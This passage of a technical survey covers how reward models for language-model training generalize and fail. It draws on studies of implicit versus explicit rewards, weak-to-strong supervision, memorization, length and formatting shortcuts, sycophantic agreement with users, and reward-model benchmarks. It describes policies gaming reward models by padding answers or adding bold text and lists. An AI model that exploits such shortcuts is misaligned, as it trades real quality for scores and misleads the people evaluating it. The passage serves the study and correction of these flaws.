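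Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this, although the first author of the earlier study is among them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer stays within a fixed multiple of where it began:

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\; e^{\,\delta/\beta}$$

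With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiple is about 22,000. A model that began with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A small model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The small model never wrote a valid route itself, so a good implicit reward doesn't require a good generator, though limited capacity could still hurt performance on ordinary chat data.

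Razin and colleagues trace the problem to individual tokens instead. Suppose training teaches a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" as a reply. If the hidden states stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's score for some other reply $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l) \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the angle brackets are an inner product. "Absolutely" has a hidden state more like that of "Yes" than that of "No", so its score rises too. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, which must sum to one. Making "Yes" more probable takes probability away from its alternatives, and "Absolutely" is one of them.

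One test used a handful of handwritten replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, so they almost always preferred the wrong side when the wording changed.

Real data gave a less tidy result. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and the average accuracies were:

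| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, with the answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The token explanation fits the second row in that it predicts no particular advantage for explicit models on math and code, but it doesn't explain why they did 10 points worse there. By contrast, the earlier study's explicit Gemma 2B model, also trained on UltraFeedback, outscored the implicit one on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, 83.0% to 71.7%.

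The two studies' results also differ on familiar data. In the first row above, the implicit reward is 10.6 points behind, but the average gap on UltraFeedback in the earlier study was only 1.7. Training settings are a likely reason. Lin and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, which led them to give DPO two passes over the data and the explicit model one. On Gemma 7B, DPO would have reached 80.0% instead of 80.5% with a single pass at a higher learning rate, and the shorter run might have transferred better to other datasets.

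A third comparison, *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap. It trained three models on each of five datasets. On familiar data, the average accuracies of the two kinds of reward were within 3 points of each other, but on other datasets about the same broad subject, chat or safety, the implicit reward was 7 to 12 points behind. On unfamiliar data, models trained on chat data mostly scored close to 50%, the level of guessing. Those trained on safety data scored 66% to 71% on the other safety dataset, although the paper describes nearly all of its results on unfamiliar data as close to 50%.

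The implicit reward scored worst after training on Anthropic's helpfulness data, when it got only 14% to 19% of RewardBench's chat pairs right. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward was consistently favoring some feature more common in the worse answers. The paper attributes this to a bias toward the model's own style, which makes its probabilities unreliable for answers of unusual length or vocabulary. A consistent preference for shorter answers could produce such a reversal.

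The same paper also trained models with both losses at once and read the reward from the scoring layer. On other datasets of the same type, these models were 0.9 to 2.3 points more accurate than ordinary explicit models. The problem therefore seems to come from calculating the reward from token probabilities, rather than from DPO's loss damaging the model's internal representation.

### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

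Explicit reward models still lost about 10 points in the comparison across six datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* using *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels data in place of a human supervisor and a larger model learns from those labels. This setup is meant to resemble a future in which people can no longer reliably judge AI systems' work.

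They split each dataset's training pairs in half. A weak teacher learned from the true labels on one half and then estimated, for each pair in the other half, the probability $q$ that the first answer was better. The strong student, whose own estimate is $p$, minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} = -\,q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so the student learns the teacher's doubts as well as its verdicts. A second strong model, trained on true labels, showed what the student might have achieved. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student, the accuracies on three helpfulness datasets were, in percent:

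| Trained on | Tested on | Weak teacher | Student | Student with ANCHOR | Strong model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
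| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1 | 62.7 | 66.6 | 64.7 |

The student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that gains on familiar data can hide failures on other data.

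The title overstates this somewhat. The ordinary student beat its teacher in all six unfamiliar pairings in the table, and in four of them by a wider margin than on familiar data. Every model was less accurate on unfamiliar data, including the one trained on true labels. Across all the paper's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with both Llama and Qwen models, ordinary students were 6.4 points less accurate on an unfamiliar dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's own true labels. A strong model trained on true labels from a different dataset was 5.2 points less accurate by the same comparison, so weak labels account for only about 1.2 points of the shortfall.

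### How ANCHOR works

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset replaces generally useful features in the model's hidden states with features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the hidden states away from those of a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_a,\, y_b\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\| h_t(x,y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(x,y) \big\|^2$$

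Here $h_t$ is the last-layer hidden state at the $t$-th token of an answer, $T_y$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The two answers in the pair are $y_a$ and $y_b$, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning similarly constrains a policy's outputs. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and is not needed afterwards.

On average, ANCHOR raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 0.9 points over ordinary students, which closed most of the gap that came from weak labels. The effect varied a lot. Accuracy rose by almost 7 points when models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, but fell by 2.5 points when the two datasets were swapped. Le and colleagues used familiar validation data to choose $\lambda$, but they chose it on the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the setting with the largest gain.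 In a more practical test, where the reward model picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers, ANCHOR improved accuracy by 2.2 points.

It is less certain that keeping the hidden states close to the original is the best way to restrain fine-tuning. When models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, stopping training early produced about a third of ANCHOR's gain. Penalizing changes to the weights beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but helped much less on Anthropic Helpful. The strongest version of ANCHOR, which kept the hidden states closest to the original, was less accurate than the weakest. Restraining fine-tuning clearly helps in this setting, but the best method seems to depend on the target dataset.

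One Qwen result shows a limit of such methods. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8%, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. A strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels from the same dataset wouldn't have raised the student above its teacher.

### Several shifts at once

Datasets meant to measure helpfulness can differ widely in their prompts and responses. In HelpSteer3, the average prompt is 565 tokens long and the average preferred response is 389. In Anthropic Helpful, the averages are 162 and 56. Training on one and testing on the other therefore involves both prompt shift and response shift.

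Testing on a different dataset also changes the meaning of "better". Anthropic's annotators chose between two answers, several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on several qualities. A reward model that had learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly could still rank answers differently from Anthropic's labelers, and each difference would count as an error. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these causes. The main experiment of Lin and colleagues has the same limitation, but their two controlled tests kept the labeling standard fixed. The implicit reward still did worse in those tests, so differences in labeling can't fully explain its deficit.

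Nor would more data from the original dataset necessarily help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the average Bradley–Terry loss is, up to constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs in the data}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{labelers' preference} \,\|\, \text{model's preference}\big)\Big]$$

Training fits the model to the labelers' preferences only on the pairs they compared, and each kind of pair counts in proportion to how often it appears. If a dataset never compares a 50-token answer with a 400-token one, the model's preference between them depends on how it extrapolates.

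### GENIES

In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) mostly avoided disputes over labels by pairing clearly good answers with clearly bad ones. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. They fine-tuned LLaMA 30B, a model from early 2023, on about 650 examples at a time.

Some of the shifts are simply large, and reward models did surprisingly well on these. A model trained only on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

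These results may overstate how well the reward models generalize. ChatGPT wrote many of the datasets, and in many others it wrote only the bad answers. If its deliberately bad answers share some feature across subjects, a reward model could learn to recognize that feature in Python problems and then use it to judge answers to history questions.

The other shifts test for specific failures. In one dataset, the prompts include a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction, and a model trained on math problems chose the obedient answer only 46% of the time. In another, the instruction is to give an unhelpful answer, and a model trained on history questions correctly chose that answer only 12% of the time. A model trained on visual puzzles scored 13% on questions designed to tempt people into an intuitive mistake. Clymer and colleagues conclude that their reward models had learned features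 that usually accompany following the instruction, rather than learning to judge whether an answer follows it.

One candidate is how ordinary the text looks. A language model that hasn't been fine-tuned can choose between answers by picking the one to which it assigns a higher probability per token. The fine-tuned reward models agreed with this crude rule on 70% of test examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%.

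How well the rule worked on the training data barely predicted how often the reward model later made the same mistakes ($r = 0.2$), which is evidence against the idea that the models learned the rule as a shortcut because it worked there. Clymer and colleagues tentatively suggest that fine-tuning teaches reward models to rely on whatever features were common in the pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. Moving from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the large shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones.

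They combined 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven methods. The best, *mass mean shift*, does not change the model's weights. It averages the model's internal activations for good answers and for bad ones, then scores new answers along the direction of the difference between the two averages. Its gain over the untuned rule was 12% of what the model could achieve with training on the target data, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of 48%. It was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. On familiar data, it was less accurate than fine-tuning, at 86% against 94%.

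Adding a little data from the target dataset often helped more than changing the method. For most of the shifts tested, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target dataset completely changed how the model generalized. Length was the exception. A model trained on pairs where the shorter answer was better kept choosing shorter answers even when 10% of its training pairs favored the longer one.

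## What reward models memorize and the shortcuts they use

Length, which was hard to unlearn in GENIES, is the best-known *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with preference in the training data but is not the reason for it. Shortcuts are hard to spot on familiar data because they usually give the right answer there. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for them by comparing how reward models judge the same pair with and without having trained on it.

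### Counterfactual memorization

Take a pair in which a person preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Its *counterfactual memorization* is

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\text{after training on it}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{without training on it}}$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a reward model gives to the person's choice. The averages run over many reward models, each trained on a different subset of the data.

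Suppose the reward models trained on a pair give the right choice an average probability of 0.90, and five trained without it give 0.30, 0.45, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.40, which average 0.40. The pair's memorization is the difference, 0.50. Models trained only on the other pairs slightly favor the wrong answer, and models get this pair right only by learning it individually. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.92 has a memorization of only 0.03, because models already learn the right answer from the other pairs.

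Verhoeven and colleagues measured this on two datasets. In PRISM, users rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, which yields 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, users picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, which yields 137,000 pairs. The researchers drew 25 subsets of each dataset and used each subset to train a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B. Every pair was included in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. Each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so a reward model could not learn someone's tastes from some pairs and apply them to pairs left out of its training.

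Training made three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after the first. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes make memorization easier to study but probably also exaggerate it.

To find out which pairs the reward models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, including length, tone and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets record about users and models. They used a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from this information. It explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

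### Clear preferences, familiar styles and long answers

On PRISM, reward models were highly accurate on response pairs that a user had rated far apart if they had trained on those pairs, but the rating gap made little difference to accuracy on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that an ideal reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorize only the close ones.

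This is the least convincing of the three findings. The training loss for PRISM pushed for a larger difference in reward when the ratings were further apart, so part of the pattern was built in. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and the size of the preference was still the strongest predictor. But in that dataset, size measures how much different users agreed about the same answers. When users disagree, the data contain the same pair with opposite labels, and no reward model can fit both. A wide gap in ratings also shows only that the user was sure, and the reason may be hard to see in the text, as when someone strongly prefers the answer that shares their politics.

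Reward models also memorize traces of how a dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have relied on style. This shortcut often works, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.81 to 0.85). It fails when a usually weaker model writes the better answer. Reward models did somewhat worse on such pairs if they had trained on them and much worse if they had not.

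Reliance on style could help explain why the reward models tested by Hong and colleagues lost more accuracy on answers from new models than on new prompts. A reward model's training data doesn't show how often people prefer an unfamiliar style, and the model may mistake that style for one it was trained on.

All of Community Alignment's answers come from one model, so its traces are different. Memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and conclude that the reward models memorized a trace of the recruitment. The users' choices may also have been less consistent, or different from the majority's. Either would lead to more memorization, because a reward model can only fit a label that the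 rest of the data does not predict by memorizing it.

The third finding is that length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on PRISM pairs that were new to the reward models as on pairs they had trained on. On new pairs, the reward models tended to favor the longer answer and the one that complied with the request. They often got exceptions to these patterns right only after training on them. In the most memorized pairs, the preferred answer was typically brief, sometimes a single word. Of the findings, this one matters most for training policies, because every answer a policy writes during reinforcement learning is new to the reward model and is therefore scored using these patterns without the memorized exceptions.

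These are associations, and longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways, so length itself may not have driven the verdicts. The reward models were also small. A rerun on a smaller scale with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and the same main predictors, but that model is still much smaller than leading reward models.

### Length alone as a reward

Researchers had known for years that reinforcement learning makes answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on WebGPT and two other datasets: Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences between chat replies. They then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

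$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever they contain. Language models standing in for human annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
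| Mean length before and after training on the learned reward (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in learned reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did as well as the learned one on all three datasets, within the margin of error for 500 prompts. Singhal and colleagues calculated the second row by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty and more overlap, the share was 15%.

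The last row suggests that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did not beat the starting model, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and toward more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the learned rewards, which added nothing measurable, than for the claim that only length matters.

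On WebGPT, the reward model learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which suggests that reward model had learned a good deal besides length.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Balancing the data means retraining the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of a finished one. They treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they score a large set of answers and fit a smooth curve, $\hat r(\text{length})$, through the rewards. They then subtract the curve's contribution from the gap between two answers:

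$$\text{calibrated gap} = \big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \big(\hat r(\text{length}_1) - \hat r(\text{length}_2)\big)$$

Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 3.0 and a 1,000-character answer scores 2.6. If the curve's values at those lengths are 2.5 and 1.8, the calibrated gap is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, and the typical correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated rewards to pick preference pairs for DPO. These are the resulting LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

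| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Calibration added 7 to 10 points. The fixed penalty, which subtracts 0.001 per character, achieved most of that gain in three of the four rows. But one penalty cannot suit every reward model, because their scores have different scales. The calibration curve adapts to each model and can also correct a preference for short answers.

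A length-controlled (LC) win rate favors a method that removes the effect of length from the training signal, because the score removes it too. The average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following is a more independent check. DPO lowered that average in every setup, but the drop was 0.9 to 3.0 points smaller with calibrated rewards than with the original ones.

Like AlpacaEval's length correction, the method subtracts some real quality if longer answers are better on average. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues use a constant that makes the correction partial, but someone has to choose its value.

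### Newer reward models, newer biases

Developers of recent reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited four of these models (three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI) and an older one built on DeBERTa.

In the length test, each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, and the correct ones averaged 171 words, or 477 when padded. DeBERTa was no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, apparently because removing the bias toward long answers had created a bias against them.

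The audit found four more biases:

- **Hedging:** Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.
- **Position:** Results varied by 2% to 28% with the place of the correct answer in a list of options.
- **Agreement with the user:** When the user suggested a wrong answer, the newer models sided with the user 24% to 58% of the time and DeBERTa 63%. The test used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.
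- **Model style:** Rewards correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

The last result is weak on its own, but it fits the traces of model identity in PRISM.

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the reward model's hidden states over examples with a feature, such as padding, and over matching examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. They then remove whatever part of a new answer's hidden state $h$ lies along that direction:

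$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p$$

With $W$ as the final layer's weights, the score changes by $-(p^{\top} h)(W^{\top} p)$. The correction needs few labeled examples and no retraining.

The method worked fairly well for length, hedging and position, though variation with position fell clearly in only three of the five models. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07 on answers unlike those used to find the direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell by less than a point.

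The correction failed for agreement with the user. Whenever it made a reward model less likely to accept wrong suggestions, it made the model worse in another way, such as rejecting more of the right ones. This is expected, since agreeing is correct when the user is correct, and a single direction cannot separate the two cases. Fein and colleagues think model style is similarly hard to separate from content. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes earlier remedies more broadly for either targeting one bias or assuming a simple linear relationship.

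Fein and colleagues also compared their length correction with the calibration curve when choosing the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Their method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than the curve. This is probably because the curve pools answers to many prompts, so it can remove the overall correlation with length but leave one among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-$n$ selection and much of reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. In a similar test on math problems, however, removing the bias raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

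### A formatting preference from a few hundred pairs

Reward models can also use formatting as a shortcut. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature. ArmoRM, the gold model in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, chose the version with bold text 98% of the time. It chose the version with a list 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

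To see how such a preference arises, Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the feature under study. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version, and trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold (bold pairs added) | Chooses lists (list pairs added) |
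|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most 500 added pairs. That is surprisingly few, but after the deletions they were the only evidence about bold text in the training data, and they all favored it.

The percentages also measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. When two answers have the same content, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides which one scores higher. A reward model could favor the bold answer in 88% of these pairs and still score a correct plain answer above a wrong bold one.

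Ordinary data can have the same effect without any added pairs. In a binarized version of UltraFeedback, 34.5% of preferred answers contain lists, compared with 27.9% of rejected ones. Despite this small difference, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs without deleting anything chose the version with a list 92.5% of the time.

Policies then amplified the bias toward formatting. Even with the filtered reward model, DPO made Llama 3 8B use more bold text and lists. Methods that keep collecting new answers during training increased formatting even more. With a reward model biased toward both features, iterative DPO used about as much formatting after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and its use of formatting kept increasing. Models learn to add bold text early in training because it is easier than improving an argument.

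Deleting all formatted answers was a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method gave the reward model two outputs during training, one for quality and one for formatting, and discouraged the quality score from varying with the amount of formatting. Using only the quality score reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

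### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

A reward model can score an answer's length and formatting without considering the prompt. Bradley–Terry training does not prevent this, because answers rarely appear in more than one training pair, and raising the preferred answer's score lowers the loss whether or not that score depends on the prompt.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* with QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model at the time. They kept pairs of answers from its training data but replaced each prompt with others chosen at random. The gaps between the two rewards stayed centered on their original values. In the earlier experiment by LeVine and colleagues, prompts made of random words also did surprisingly little harm.

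Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two answers into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) = \underbrace{\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)}_{\text{prompt-free}} + \underbrace{\Delta r_{\text{related}}(x, y_1, y_2)}_{\text{prompt-related}}$$

The *prompt-free gap* is the preference the reward model would have if the prompt were unknown, as Mao and colleagues put it in their slides. The prompt-related gap is what knowing the prompt adds. To separate them, they choose the prompt-free gap so that the remainder favors neither answer on average over the prompts that might have led to them:

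$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a reward model scores a long answer above a short one by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 under three equally likely prompts. A prompt-free gap of 1.5 leaves prompt-related gaps of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38 that the long answer is preferred, which average one half. Now suppose a user asks for a one-line reply, and the prompt-related gap moves to −1.0, in favor of the short answer. The total gap is still 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the long answer scores higher. The prompt-free part matters under prompt shift because it stays the same on every new prompt, including those where the answer it favors is worse.

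Some prompt-free preferences are reasonable, since garbled text is a bad reply to almost any prompt. The split between prompt-free and prompt-related preferences also depends on the answers fitting several prompts. If two answers could only be replies to one question, the formula, taken literally, would count the whole gap between their rewards as prompt-free, even if the reward model used the question to score them.

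The remedy is to train first on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and leave the others for later. Mao and colleagues tested this with a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B, using data in which the longer answer won 80% of the time. The average RewardBench score was 55.8%, up from 50.6% with ordinary training. The improvement may have come mainly from giving more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. A comparison with length-balanced data would show how much splitting the pairs by gap contributes.

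They also built a dataset in which a changed prompt reverses the right choice. They added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to some of the original prompts, whichever made the previously rejected answer the better one. A reward model trained the ordinary way on this mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. With their method, the model scored 51.6%, so the conflicting labels barely lowered the score.

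On a standard collection of 300,000 pairs, the method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B from 72% to 82%. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial combinations of prompts and answers to the training data, reached 77%. The advantage over RRM was smaller for policies trained with DPO. Their LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.6% with the method, 39.5% with RRM and 30.5% with ordinary reward training.

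## Reward-model benchmarks and how well they predict the trained policy

Training a policy is expensive, so developers with several reward models to choose from usually compare their benchmark scores first. This comparison only helps if training with the higher-scoring reward model also produces the better policy. RewardBench, the usual benchmark since 2024, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. By December 2024, the leading reward models scored 95% on it.

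### New prompts and one right answer in four

RewardBench takes many of its pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which researchers also use to test finished policies. When the prompts are the same, a reward model's score can seem to predict the policy's score without showing whether it would do so on other prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot. They also made sure that none of the 1,865 overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models.

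The benchmark covers factual accuracy, math, safety and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A fifth group, called Focus, tests whether an answer fits the question. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong answer describes the bombings' environmental effects. Most leading reward models score above 90% on this group, so they usually give a lower score to an answer to a different question, despite the prompt-free preferences described earlier.

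In these five groups, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The sixth group, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The model should score every right color above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right colors' scores.

Scores fell by about 20 points from the first RewardBench. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, list both scores for a number of models, in percent:

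| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 |
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 67.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 |

Part of the fall comes from the format. If INF-ORM got 95.1% of comparisons right and its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones 86% of the time (0.951³). Errors tend to occur together when comparisons share a right answer, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. The format therefore explains at most 9 of the 19 points, and the rest comes from harder material.

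Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. In the full list, other developers' models scored an average of 21 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, while Malik and colleagues' own models scored 16 points lower. This is weak evidence, because their own models were the ones that scored best on RewardBench 2 out of many training runs. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not build as a reward model, scored 22 points lower.

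### Choosing answers and training a policy

In *best-of-N* selection, a policy writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning only, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including math, coding and AlpacaEval 2.0. They scored the answers picked by each of 113 reward models. Each reward model's average score across the seven tests correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

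For reinforcement learning, they started from the same Tulu model and trained it against 17 reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for this). The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The columns for selection and PPO use different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
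| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

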